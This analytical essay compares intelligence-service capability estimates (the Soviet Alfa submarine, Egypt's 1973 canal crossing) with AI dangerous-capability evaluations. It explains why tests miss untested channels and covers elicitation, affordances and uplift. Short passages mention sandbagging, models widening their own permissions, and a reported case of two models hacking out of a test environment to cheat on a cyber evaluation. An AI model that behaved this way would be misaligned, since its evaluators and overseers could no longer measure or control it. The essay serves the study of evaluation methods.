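# Why evaluators underrate capabilities that work through unfamiliar channels

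## How an assessment can miss a capability

A capability assessment is an estimate of what a state, an armed group or a machine could do, as opposed to what it has done or intends to do. Intelligence services assess foreign armies and weapons programmes. More recently, AI companies and government institutes have begun to assess AI models, mostly to learn whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In both fields, assessors rarely see the capability itself and have to infer it from evidence such as photographs, intercepted signals or test scores.

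Capability assessments have produced both overestimates and underestimates, but one kind of underestimate recurs. The assessor checks the known ways of reaching an outcome, finds them closed or very hard, and concludes that the outcome is out of reach. Meanwhile, the party being assessed reaches it in a way the assessor never checked.

Here, a capability is what a state, group or AI system can bring about under stated conditions, whether or not it intends to. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a philosophical version of this idea for machine learning, in which a system can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". A channel is a route by which a capability produces its effect, such as a type of weapon, a software tool, a conversation or a division of labour. A proxy is something observable that the assessor measures in place of the capability,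 such as performance on a biology exam in place of usefulness in a laboratory.

### How analysts make an estimate

In intelligence work, an estimate is a service's formal judgment of what another state can or will do. Sherman Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, illustrated the parts of an estimate with an imaginary briefing about an airfield. A reconnaissance photograph shows a runway 10,000 feet long. This is an observation, about as close to fact as intelligence work gets. The briefing officer adds that the airfield is almost certainly military, because only military aircraft are parked there and the support buildings look like those at known bases. This is an inference, which Kent put at about 90 percent. The officer then says that the other country could easily lengthen the runways, and probably will. Nobody can know whether it will, since its leaders may not have decided.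 But "could easily" is a separate judgment, about feasibility, and it rests on what the officer believes about terrain and construction.

In the United States, the most formal product of this kind is the National Intelligence Estimate. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 memo by Eric Rosenbach and Aki Peritz, describes how one is produced. A senior officer circulates terms of reference that define the key questions. Analysts from several agencies write a draft, agency representatives review it line by line and assign confidence levels, and the agency heads approve it. Because the questions are set first, a route they leave out may get little attention later. The memo also describes "layering", a fault that Senate investigators found in the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, in which analysts based new judgments on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward.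 Layering can lead analysts to treat a guess about what is feasible as a premise.

Robert Clark's *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis* lists six sources that a technical analyst uses to judge feasibility: photographs, signals, human sources, foreign literature, the results of American research, and the basic laws of physics. The laws of physics hold in every country, but results from a country's own laboratories are a much less reliable guide, because a failure there may reflect a bad experiment or a lack of interest.

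Evaluators can miss a capability through mirror-imaging, which means assuming that others will build, value or find feasible what one's own side would. In *The Scientific Intelligencer*, R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran British scientific intelligence in the Second World War, describes an example from 1942. Aerial photographs showed two large radar dishes at each German night-fighter station, only one of them ringed by searchlights. Jones's staff inferred that one dish tracked the British bomber and the other tracked the German fighter sent to meet it. British radar experts disagreed, because the British used a second dish as a spare and had found it hard to combine plots from two sets accurately enough for an interception. They were right about British radar, but German engineers built their sets to a higher absolute accuracy and used them as Jones's staff had inferred.

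### How developers test an AI model

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the usual practice, which begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause which harm and by what steps. Specialists expand this into scenarios, and the developer writes tasks that stand in for parts of them. The evaluators then decide which tools the model may use and try to get the best performance out of it, which is called elicitation. Elicitation covers prompting, further training, extra computing time and the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. In many tests the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal. The evaluators score the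 results and judge whether the model has crossed a threshold, a level of capability that the developer has said in advance would call for stronger safeguards.

The tests differ in what they can show. The least demanding kind compares a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe, often on standard question sets. A "bottleneck" assessment tests for a specific skill that experts think an attacker would lack, such as wet-laboratory technique. The most demanding kind simulates a long stretch of the threat scenario, sometimes with one group of novices using the model and another working without it. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, or how much more people achieve with the AI system than with the means they already had. A bottleneck assessment depends on the experts having found the right bottleneck. A simulation doesn't depend on that, but it still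 follows a scenario that somebody wrote down.

The rest of the assessment therefore depends on the threat model. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the same order of work for hacking, in which firms map the possible pathways to harm and then build targeted evaluations from that map. Developers know that they may miss some pathways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to make a compelling case that no untested threat model carries substantial risk. The reviewers marked the company down because it had not explained how it would make that case. It is hard to see how any company could make it fully, because it would have to account for threat models it has not identified.

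The choice of tools matters as much as the choice of tasks. An affordance is an action that a system's surroundings make possible, such as running code, reaching the internet or writing to a person. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written at the London group Apollo Research, used the idea to separate what a system can do from what its setting lets it do. They distinguished three sets of behaviours:

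- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances at all. A model may be able to browse the web in this sense while sitting on a disconnected machine.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. The disconnected model cannot browse.
- Reachable capabilities add whatever the system could do after obtaining further affordances from where it stands. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse, and so can find an online calculator.

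A test measures a model's contextual capabilities in the test setting. If the developer later connects the model to more tools, its contextual capabilities grow but its absolute capabilities stay the same. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives more practical examples: access to email lets a system use whatever skill it has at corresponding with people, and control over cloud accounts lets it allocate computing resources to itself or widen its own permissions. The calculator case is harder for an evaluator because the model acquires the missing tool itself, so a list of the tools supplied at the start would not include that tool.

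### The best tested route and the best route

The central point can be put in one line of mathematics. Let A be the set of all channels open to the adversary or AI system, and let p(a) be the chance of success through channel a when the system uses it as well as it can. Suppose the assessor tests only some of the channels, a set S contained in A. Then:

max over S of p(a) ≤ max over A of p(a)

The best result among the tested channels cannot exceed the best result among all channels, and the two are equal only if one of the tested channels produces the overall best result.

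Suppose there are three ways into a building's computer network. The assessor tests two, which succeed 5% and 10% of the time, and reports that the best route works 10% of the time. The true figure is 40%, the success rate of the untested third route. A thousand more trials on the two tested routes would only narrow the error bars around 10%, which might make the reader more confident in the wrong number.

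Even 40% can be too low. If an attacker has time to try all three routes in turn, and failing at one does not affect the chances of the others, the probability of getting in is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60), or about 49%. A combination of routes is also a route, so it belongs in A, but assessors who test each route separately leave it out of S.

The inequality compares true success rates, but an assessor reports measured ones, written m(a) for channel a. If the evaluators elicit badly, m(a) falls below p(a) and the underestimate grows. If the test is easier than the real task, m(a) can rise above p(a), and the inequality then no longer rules out an overestimate. For example, if the evaluators try the second route on a practice network with no guards or alarms and it succeeds 60% of the time, they report 60%, although the best real route offers 40%. Testing an easier proxy skill has the same effect,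 since a model may answer exam questions about a procedure far better than it can guide a beginner through it.

Chance can also make an assessment overstate a capability. If ten routes each have a true success rate of 10%, and the assessor tries each one ten times, the best observed rate will average about 26%, because the assessor is picking the luckiest route. So an assessor can safely infer from untested channels that the true capability is higher than reported only when the measurements on the tested channels are accurate or too low.

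### What a failed attempt proves

An AI system that completes a task has shown that it can do it, but a system that fails may still have the capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes this difference in terms of bounds. A success establishes a lower bound, meaning that the capability is at least that great and may be greater. A failure leaves that bound unchanged, and it does not establish an upper bound because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the best that the system can do.

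One example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark. In the original tests, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws it faced. In this kind of bug, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Another team, Project Naptime, put the same model into a new scaffold without retraining it. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The original figure was too low, whether the scaffold counts as better elicitation or as a new channel.

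Barnett and Thiergart limit the argument where the danger is human misuse. In that case, evaluators only need to find what attackers could get out of the model, and they may have advantages over attackers, such as versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart still think current evaluations fall short of this standard. The standard does not apply to an AI system acting on its own, because the system might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

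A failure to find a capability still seems to be some evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and would detect it 80% of the time if it were there. A negative result should then lower the probability to about 17%. If the evaluator would detect it only 20% of the time, because the test leaves out the most likely channels, the same result lowers the probability only to about 44%. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the test covers the possible channels, which is what the evaluator knows least about.

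The opposite error is to treat every absence of evidence as a sign that something is hidden. Clark, who thought it almost impossible to disprove anything in technical intelligence, recalled that in the early 1960s the US Air Force estimated year after year that the Soviet Union was probably developing a certain type of interceptor radar. A decade later, as far as he could tell, it still had not done so. Evaluators who can't set an upper limit on a capability have reason to be uncertain, but the lack of a limit is not evidence that the capability exceeds what has been shown.

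Researchers call it sandbagging when a model underperforms on purpose. This is a different problem, because it can invalidate a test even when the test covers the right channel.

### Four ways to miss a channel

Sometimes an assessment misses a capability because nobody thought of it. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) excerpts the economist's foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, where he wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A contingency they have not studied looks strange, so they think it unlikely and do not study it. Jones's own staff made a similar mistake about the German flying bomb. They found one fuel store on each launching site, worked out that it could hold enough hydrogen peroxide for the usual stock of twenty bombs, and concluded that peroxide drove the motor. The bombs arrived already filled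 with another fuel. Barnett and Thiergart expect the problem to be worse for AI, because models learn from such different material than people do. A language model also trained on genetic data, for example, might identify a biological threat that no human expert would think to list.

Second, someone may think of the channel, but experts judge it unworkable. American specialists did not believe in a titanium submarine, and Jones describes a similar error about the German V-2 rocket. Photographs showed an object about 45 feet long. British experts knew only rockets that burned solid cordite in a heavy steel case, so they put the weight at 80 tons and reasoned that such a rocket would be pointless without a warhead of about 10 tons. After a trial rocket fell in Sweden in June 1944, Jones's staff recognised from the wreckage that it burned liquid oxygen. They told the War Cabinet that it weighed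 12 tons and carried a one-ton warhead, while the experts were still calling so light a rocket impossible. The experts overestimated the warhead because they did not know the channel, so the four ways of missing a channel do not always lead to an underestimate.

Jones blamed what he called principles of impotence. Physics has advanced by accepting that certain things cannot be done, and a scientist whose experiment has failed is tempted to conclude that it, too, was impossible and to discourage colleagues from trying. For this reason, Clark called a weapon that the other side builds and one's own side does not "the most dangerous case". Parts of the American intelligence community warned of Soviet anti-ship missiles in the early 1960s, but few took the warning seriously until such a missile sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967. This is one form of technological surprise, in which a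 new technology, or a new use or combination of known ones, catches a country unprepared.

The rules of an assessment can also exclude a channel, often for good reason. Evaluators may not want a model to attack real computers or real people. The result is then valid for the restricted setting, but readers make a mistake if they apply it to a wider one. Models can also break the rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models hacked their way out of a closed environment to cheat on a cyber test.

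Finally, assessors may examine the right channel but use a measure that misses its effect. James Wirtz, writing in Military Strategy Magazine about Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, cites reports that Israeli intelligence had the invasion plan at least a year earlier and that border monitors had watched Hamas rehearse. Officials did not dispute the reports, but they thought the plan was beyond Hamas's means. Days before the attack, they expected Hamas to be able to breach the barrier in a few places at most. It broke through in about thirty. Wirtz argues that the officials had judged the military balance correctly but had measured Hamas against an alerted army, when the whole purpose of the plan was to attack before the army was alerted.

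## A titanium submarine that American experts thought could not be built

In 1969, people walking along the Neva River in Leningrad saw a small, modern-looking submarine tied up at the Sudomekh shipyard. The last boats to come out of the yard's assembly shed had been Foxtrot-class diesel submarines, so Western analysts classified the new one as a diesel successor. It was actually a nuclear submarine with a titanium hull, which NATO named the Alfa. American specialists argued for most of the next decade about whether the Soviet Union could build such a submarine.

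Gerhardt Thamm's *Unravelling a Cold War Mystery* (2007) gives the fullest account of the argument. Thamm was also a participant. He took over the US Navy's analysis of the Alfa in 1978, and his side won. According to CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2008), the journal issue with the declassified article, he wrote it while working for Naval Intelligence as a team leader and analyst. We have only his word for what the expert panels concluded. Other accounts confirm some of the rest of his story and contradict parts of it.

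### The evidence for titanium

Herb Lord, a senior submarine analyst in Naval Intelligence, concluded that the boat was nuclear from the way the yard was fitting it out. At about 79 metres, it was the smallest nuclear attack submarine in the world. Near the assembly area, analysts also noticed a "highly reflective" section of pressure hull, the inner hull that keeps out the sea. They had never seen one like it. Lord asked to receive every report that mentioned shiny or oddly coloured submarine parts. Over time, similar sections turned up at Severodvinsk, a yard far to the north connected to Leningrad by an inland waterway.

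He then went back through years of reports. Some described changes to the outside of the assembly halls, and others described unusual railway cars and tank cars. Soviet output of titanium sponge, the porous raw form of the metal, was rising. None of this was conclusive, and the production figures were especially uncertain. The CIA had acknowledged in an early memorandum on the Soviet titanium industry that its estimates were inferred, because Soviet writers left out quantities and plant locations.

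The case for titanium rested partly on elimination. Lord had ruled out aluminium, stainless steel and glass fibre, which left titanium and the high-strength steels that navies normally use. Those steels turn almost black after long exposure to the weather, but the hull sections were bright.

Thamm says that a 1971 CIA paper, *Use of Titanium by the Soviet Shipbuilding Industry*, supported Lord by concluding that the Soviets had learned to shape and weld heavy titanium plates. The agency seems to have been divided, however. *The Soviet Attack Submarine Force*, a CIA memorandum from September 1971, already treated the Alfa as a nuclear boat apparently meant for high speed and deep diving. But it was too cautious about titanium, saying only that efforts "may be under way" to develop titanium pressure hulls, and it did not connect them with the Alfa. It also overestimated the production rate,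 suggesting that nine Alfas could be operational by 1975, when none was.

Human sources also reported a new submarine with an unusually small crew, which some put at 15 men and others at 18 to 45. An account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare describes a physical clue that Thamm doesn't mention. Two American analysts searched a Pennsylvania scrapyard that bought unusual metals from the Soviet Union, and found a machined piece of titanium marked with a number beginning "705". The Soviet name for the Alfa later turned out to be Project 705.

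### Why the welding looked impossible

Titanium is attractive for a submarine because it is stronger than steel, about a third lighter and not magnetic, which makes the boat harder to find with a magnetic detector. It also costs three to five times as much as steel and is much harder to bend. The biggest problem is welding, because hot titanium absorbs gases from the air and turns brittle. The welder has to surround the joint with an inert gas, usually argon, until the metal cools.

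American metallurgists knew that Soviet factories could weld small titanium parts for aircraft and missiles inside sealed chambers. A submarine's hull sections are far too large for such a chamber, and shipyards are dirty. Thamm calls the objection "totally reasonable". Nobody had shown the sceptics a yard that could do it, and there were reports from the Soviet yards of serious trouble with the welds.

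According to The National Interest's *Titanium Titans of the Deep*, Soviet yards built sealed halls large enough for the job, filled them with argon, and gave the welders a separate supply of air. The experts were right that titanium welds fail in open air, but they wrongly assumed that a shipyard had to weld in open air, which was only the practice at existing shipyards. No Western navy had found it worthwhile to build such a hall.

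A titanium submarine had been at sea for more than eight years by the time the experts met to consider the question. *Unconventional Soviet Submarines* (Bruce Rule, 2013), a recollection by a former US Navy acoustic analyst, draws on Russian publications to describe the Papa, which was larger than the Alfa and also had a titanium hull. In December 1969, the Papa ran at 42 knots for twelve hours in the White Sea. The Alfa's designers reused some of the processes developed for the Papa.

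### What the panels did with the evidence

In 1978 the CIA brought together intelligence analysts, naval engineers, metallurgists and submarine designers. A large majority agreed that the shiny objects were submarine components, and most were certain that they were not ordinary submarine steel. But many leading metallurgists thought the Soviets probably could not bend and weld thick titanium in a shipyard. One expert used several dozen formulae from published work to argue that titanium alloys dissolve in seawater, although titanium resists seawater better than steel. A few participants suggested that the parts were covered in aluminium paint, or that the whole display at Sudomekh was a deception.

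The CIA showed old and new evidence to another panel of outside experts, and most of them again said that the Soviets probably could not produce titanium hulls in series. This time Naval Intelligence, with support from CIA analysts, overruled them and published its own assessment.

In 1969 the analysts lacked evidence. They had a few photographs of a boat at a yard with a history of diesel construction, so calling it a diesel was a sensible first guess. By 1978 the experts had the evidence but rejected what it implied. Suppose that everything Lord and Thamm had collected was 50 times more likely if the Soviets were building titanium hulls than if they were not. Someone who initially gave such a programme a 30% chance should have ended at about 96%. A metallurgist who started at 1%, because he considered the welding all but impossible, should have ended at about 34%, and would still have thought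 the programme probably did not exist.

So a panel could reason correctly from the photographs and still get the answer wrong. More photographs of shiny metal would have helped only slowly. The sceptics needed evidence about the welding itself, or a reason to doubt that American experience was a good guide to it.

### American practice as the yardstick

Experience with American submarines shaped the verdict at least as much as metallurgy did. The US Navy used pressurised-water reactors, which had a good safety record, and considered reactors cooled by liquid metal less safe. It also preferred sailors at the controls to automation. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. When reports of the tiny crew came in, his team believed that nobody could run a nuclear submarine with so few men and that automating its vital controls would be irresponsible. Naval Intelligence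 shelved the reports for a time.

Much of the American case against the Alfa was that building it would be irresponsible, because the metal was expensive, the reactor was risky and the automation was unwise. The US Navy had good grounds for refusing each of these trade-offs, but American experts were mirror-imaging when they took those grounds as evidence that the Soviet Navy could not accept them.

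Americans had considered similar ideas themselves. The Naval Submarine League's *Alfa Class*, a technical history by the Moscow researcher Igor Sutyagin, compares the original concept to a light submarine that Rickover favoured in the early 1950s, and the control room to an American proposal of 1958–1965. The US Navy had also tried a liquid-metal reactor in the submarine *Seawolf* and considered it a failure. Evaluators can easily rule out a method that their own side has tried and dropped, as happened again with the method Iraq chose to enrich uranium.

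Rule's memoir shows how the same habit affected estimates of speed. In the 1960s, he recalls, Rickover's office would not at first accept that the Soviets had working nuclear submarines, and had them called "unconventional" in intelligence reports. Later it held the estimated top speed of the November, the first Soviet nuclear class, to 22 knots. The office assumed that the Soviets could not fit more horsepower into a given engine space than the Americans had in *Nautilus*, their first nuclear submarine, and so estimated that the November had 15,000 horsepower. The November actually had 37,000 and could do almost 30 knots.

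For a given hull, the power needed rises roughly with the cube of the speed:

P₂ / P₁ ≈ (v₂ / v₁)³

The November fits the cube rule well, since (30/22)³ and 37,000/15,000 are both about 2.5. The same error was larger for the Alfa. Rule says Naval Intelligence lowered its estimate of the boat's speed from 32 knots to 28 because it did not believe so small a hull could hold enough power for 32. The Naval Submarine League history gives the real figures as 38,000 horsepower and 41 knots. By the cube rule, 28 knots would have taken only about 12,000 horsepower, roughly a third of the actual figure.

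Western analysts had not accounted for the reactor, whose liquid lead-bismuth coolant allowed much more power in the same space. They had already seen a Soviet boat with such a reactor without recognising it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, they believed for decades that the Soviets had lengthened one or more November-class submarines during overhauls. There was only one such longer boat, and it was a separate design with two liquid-metal reactors. As at Sudomekh, analysts had classified an unfamiliar submarine as the nearest familiar type.

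Mirror-imaging only partly explains the mistake. American analysts also believed that Soviet designers moved in small, safe steps and kept unproven technology out of production models. They had formed that belief by watching the Soviet Navy rather than their own, and it had served them well until the Alfa.

### The speed measurement and the torpedo savings

In March 1979, American sensors picked up the second Alfa on trials in the Barents Sea, and analysts calculated that it had exceeded 40 knots underwater. The speed settled the argument about the submarine's horsepower, though it could not show what the hull was made of. Naval Intelligence had already accepted that the hull was titanium, based on the combined evidence of photographs and reports from human sources.

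Thamm also cites as proof of success a letter of 19 January 1979, in which the head of the Naval Sea Systems Command credited the intelligence work with saving $325 million in new torpedo designs. The letter predates the speed measurement that confirmed the assessment, so the praise was for the assessment itself. Thamm does not explain how the Navy calculated that figure.

Thamm's account is also hard to reconcile with Rule's. Thamm writes that Naval Intelligence had already told the Navy's leaders that the hull was designed for more than 40 knots. Rule remembers briefing the Pentagon on a 40-knot Alfa only weeks after Naval Intelligence had cut its estimate to 28. Both men were writing from memory years later, and different offices may have held different estimates. Still, Naval Intelligence probably changed its view less neatly than Thamm suggests.

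### Was the Alfa worth building?

The sceptics were wrong about what the Soviets could build, but they had a better case on whether it was a good submarine. Thamm quotes a report that the first Alfa suffered a reactor meltdown in 1970, while Weapons and Warfare's *The Remarkable Alfa* says that its coolant solidified in 1972. The later date is more likely, since the CIA did not yet consider the boat operational in September 1971. Either way, the Soviets took it out of service and cut it in half. The next one did not join the fleet until December 1977.

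The alloy coolant turned solid below 125°C, so crews usually kept the reactor running even in port. On the second boat, almost two tons of coolant leaked into the reactor compartment, and replacing the reactor took nearly nine years. The class was also louder than contemporary American submarines, a serious weakness against an enemy that tracked submarines by sound. The Soviets built only seven, including the failed first boat.

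These problems support the US Navy's preference for pressurised water, but they did not make the Alfa useless. Its designers wanted a fast interceptor to hunt Western submarines in Soviet defensive waters, where speed might make up for some of the noise. *The Remarkable Alfa* calls it "in many ways a highly successful design". The Soviets also kept building with titanium. The CIA's *Submarine Projects* (1984), a report from a Soviet source, describes the 1983 launch of the first titanium boat of a new project.

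Once Americans accepted that the Alfa's hull was titanium, many of them overestimated how deep it could dive. A light, strong hull could in principle dive very deep, and as late as 1993 Thamm wrote that the Alfa surpassed all other submarines in diving depth. One Cold War article published by the Naval Submarine League credited it with more than 1,000 metres. Its test depth was 400 metres, which was ordinary for the time. Analysts who had correctly identified the metal guessed that it was there for deep diving, but the designers had used it to save weight.

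By the end of 1979, the Alfa was being cited in support of American shipbuilding. The House Armed Services Committee's *Report on United States Nuclear-Powered Attack Submarine Program* (1979) noted that Western sources had at first generally considered the boat a failure. It then argued against slower American submarines, citing press reports of the Alfa's 40-knot speed and deep-diving hull. Rickover also testified against slower submarines. Rule, who had briefed him on the Papa's speed a few years earlier, remembers him replying, "I don't believe you but I can use the information".

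## Egypt's crossing of the Suez Canal in 1973

Before the war of October 1973, Israeli intelligence had seen most of the components of Egypt's attack, some of them two years in advance, but did not expect Egypt to use them as it did. In the case of the Alfa submarine, by contrast, the American metallurgists had doubted one component, its titanium hull.

Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in the Six-Day War of June 1967, and the Suez Canal became the front line. At about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt attacked across the canal while Syria attacked the Golan Heights. By the next morning Egypt had some 50,000 troops and 400 tanks on the Israeli side. Israel recovered, and by the ceasefire of 24 October it had crossed the canal in the other direction and cut off an Egyptian army.

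### The Israeli "concept"

Israelis call the assumption behind the failure "the concept". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official Israeli inquiry, it had two parts: that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. The second part was correct, but it gave no reason to rule out a Syrian attack once the first had proved wrong.

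Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a US Army history published in 1996, traces Israel's assumption that Egypt was not ready for war to 1967. Israeli pilots destroyed 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground that year, and Israeli tanks then reached the canal in four days. After that, attacking across open desert without control of the air seemed suicidal. Egypt also needed long-range bombers or missiles to deter raids like those of January 1970, when its air defences failed to stop Israeli aircraft from bombing the Egyptian heartland. Senior Israeli officers thought Egypt was still a couple of years from having enough of these weapons.

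Most senior Egyptian officers thought much the same. In January 1972 the war minister, Muhammad Sadiq, argued against fighting in the near future because Egypt could not challenge the Israeli air force. The army's studies predicted 17,000 casualties in crossing the canal, and Soviet calculations put Egyptian losses as high as 35,000 in the first four days. President Anwar Sadat thought he could not wait for a stronger army, and he dismissed Sadiq that October. The Israelis' reasoning was more defensible than mirror-imaging, because they attributed to Egypt a view that its generals really held, but they missed that Sadat had overruled those generals.

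### How Egypt planned around Israeli air power

Sadat wanted to break a diplomatic stalemate. In June 1971 he told his commanders that holding "even ten centimeters" of the Sinai would change the political situation. He admitted he was exaggerating, but his aim was limited. Egypt would seize a strip of desert, inflict heavy losses and negotiate from there. It therefore did not need to defeat the Israeli air force, only to keep it from doing much damage over that strip.

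Anti-aircraft missiles gave Egypt a way to protect its troops from Israeli aircraft. CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) counts about 60 missile firing units in a belt along and west of the canal, mixed with more than 2,000 anti-aircraft guns. Their radars used so many frequencies that no fighter could carry enough equipment to jam them all. According to Gawrych, the cover reached about 20 kilometres into the Sinai. Egyptian planners limited the first phase of the attack to 12 to 15 kilometres, which was within this cover but well short of the mountain passes that most of their generals wanted to capture, 50 kilometres or more from the canal.

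Egypt next had to deal with Israeli armour. After 1967, Israel had invested in tanks and aircraft at the expense of infantry and artillery, and it counted on aircraft as "flying artillery". Egypt's first waves of infantry crossed in rubber boats with two types of portable anti-tank weapon. The RPG-7 was a shoulder-fired rocket for use at a few hundred metres. The Sagger was a longer-range missile that its operator steered through a trailing wire. The infantry were to ambush Israeli tanks beyond the canal and hold them off until Egyptian tanks arrived.

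But those tanks first had to get through a sand rampart that Israeli engineers had built along the bank, between 15 and 25 metres high by different accounts. Opening each gap meant removing 1,500 cubic metres of sand. Sixty men with a bulldozer and 600 pounds of explosives needed five to six hours if they were not under fire, and the Egyptians feared that an Israeli armoured brigade might arrive within two. At the end of 1971 a young officer suggested washing the sand away with water pumps. Five British pumps could open a gap in three hours, and replacing two of them with more powerful German pumps cut the time to two.

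### What Israel expected and what happened

The CIA says Israeli planners allowed six to eight hours for cutting through the rampart. Gawrych says they expected the Egyptians to need at least 24 hours, and perhaps 48, to break through and establish a sizeable bridgehead. Both estimates can be right, since the longer one includes the time to establish the bridgehead.

On the day, Egyptian engineers opened many of the gaps in two to three hours. In the south, the clay resisted the water, and some gaps filled with mud a metre deep. One Egyptian army finished its bridges and ferries within nine hours, and the other took more than sixteen. Even so, the CIA estimates that ferries had landed 100 tanks by 9 p.m.

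Israeli planners allowed six to eight hours, which is close to the Egyptians' own figure for a bulldozer and explosives. They may have estimated the time for the usual method quite accurately and then assumed that any other method would take as long.

Israel started with about 290 tanks in all of the Sinai. The CIA says roughly half were out of action within 36 hours, but Gawrych reports that only about 100 were still working by the end of the first morning. The Egyptians had lost 280 men killed and 20 tanks by dawn on 7 October, far less than their own staff had feared.

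Israel lost 30 aircraft over both fronts in the first 27 hours and 44 by the evening of 8 October. These losses alarmed the Israeli command, but the missiles were not especially good at shooting down aircraft. On the Egyptian front, Israel lost 1.69 aircraft per 100 sorties in the first four days and 0.61 over the whole war, which was less than half its loss rate in 1967. By this measure, the CIA calls the Egyptian performance "dismal". Yet the missiles were meant to protect the army, and they did so by forcing pilots to release their bombs from safer distances and preventing them from circling over the battlefield in search of targets. An analyst who judged the system by aircraft shot down would have rated it a failure even though it was protecting the army.

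### Were the parts new?

The CIA study describes what Israel knew about most of the parts before the war. The entries on Israel's plan to attack the missiles and on the folding bridges come from Gawrych.

| Part of the attack | What Israel knew | What Israel missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-aircraft missile belt | It was essentially complete by early 1971, and Israel planned to attack it in the first two days | Israel had no jamming equipment for the newest mobile missile, the SA-6 |
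| Crossing drill | Israel had film of a rehearsal from 1971 and knew the mechanics of the plan by the end of that year | Egypt would cross along the whole front, with no main thrust |
| Water pumps | Israelis watched an exercise with hoses on a mock sand wall in December 1971 | Egypt would use the method in a real attack |
| Earth mounds on the Egyptian bank | They stood in plain view long before the war, and observers took them for lookout posts | They were firing positions for tanks and anti-tank missiles |
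| Folding pontoon bridges | Nothing, apparently: they surprised Israel and many Western armies | Engineers could build and repair them much faster than older types |

The evidence about the anti-tank weapons is less direct. The CIA faults the Israelis for not taking "adequate account" of the missiles' effect when used by better-trained infantry, which implies that the Israelis knew about the weapons but underrated the infantry.

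Most parts of the attack were familiar to the Israelis. Only the folding bridges were clearly unknown, and Egypt had just three of the new type. But the Israelis had not worked out how each part would protect the others. The anti-aircraft missiles deprived Israeli tanks of air support. With few infantry or artillery of their own, the tanks were then easier targets for men with Saggers. The ambushes gained time for the engineers to open gaps in the sand wall, and the gaps let in the Egyptian tanks that made the bridgehead hard to dislodge. An analyst who assessed each weapon alone could have been right about all of them and still underestimated the attack. The same problem arises when AI agents that can work in teams are tested one at a time.

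Egypt's losses when it gave up part of the combination support this reading. On 14 October, under pressure to help Syria, Sadat sent armoured forces towards the passes, beyond the missile cover. They lost about 250 tanks in a day by Gawrych's count, more than Egypt had lost in the whole war until then. The loss of missile cover is not the only explanation, because the Israelis were waiting in prepared positions and had begun to receive American anti-tank missiles. But the chief of the Egyptian general staff had opposed the advance because it would take the forces beyond that cover.

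The CIA concluded that enemy tanks had hit at least 75 percent of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war, so it is easy to overstate the Sagger's role. Infantry missiles probably accounted for a larger share of the losses in the first days, when Israeli tanks attacked without infantry, but the CIA gave no separate figure for that period.

### Capability, intention and timing

Many accounts treat 1973 mainly as a failure to judge what Egypt intended and when it would act. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, distinguishes a "fundamental surprise", which the victim never considered possible, from a "situational surprise", in which the victim knew of the threat but thought it improbable at that time or in those circumstances. Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, classes 1973 as situational. Israeli intelligence focused mainly on the Egyptian and Syrian armies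 and had ample evidence of an attack, but interpreted it as an exercise. American intelligence accepted this interpretation and passed it back to Israel, where it looked like confirmation.

Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had promised 48 hours' notice of any attack, and all Israeli war plans depended on it. During a similar alarm in May 1973, he had judged war very unlikely. The government called up some reservists anyway, at great cost, and he was proved right. In the autumn, Egypt moved its forces to the canal under cover of annual manoeuvres. Israel's leaders received definite word of the attack only at about 4:30 a.m. on 6 October, and were told it would begin at 6 p.m. It began at 2 p.m. The Agranat Commission found that the mistake about the time further disrupted the deployment of troops, above all on the canal. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), the historian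 Uri Bar-Joseph puts much of the blame on a few senior intelligence officers who held to their view after the evidence had turned against it.

The commission emphasized warning partly because its inquiry was limited. According to the IDF and Defense Establishment Archive's *The "Agranat Commission" Report*, its members decided that they were not qualified to examine the whole war. Their description of the concept as rigid is also disputed. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that every government has to act on working assumptions, and that Israel's were flexible but turned out to be wrong. The retired general Gershon Hacohen argues in World Israel News' *The Yom Kippur War* that a warning of the date would not have been enough, because Israel's generals and politicians had also failed to understand what kind of war Egypt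 would fight.

Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy and intelligence, described a paradox in which the riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, and the safer it becomes for the attacker. In *Theory of Surprise*, Wirtz explains why the victim doesn't expect it, using an argument he later applied to the Hamas attack. The stronger side imagines the plan meeting an alert opponent, and so dismisses the evidence for it. The CIA found that Israelis had reasoned similarly before the war. Over the years, they had come to believe that Egypt would not start a war it had no chance of winning.

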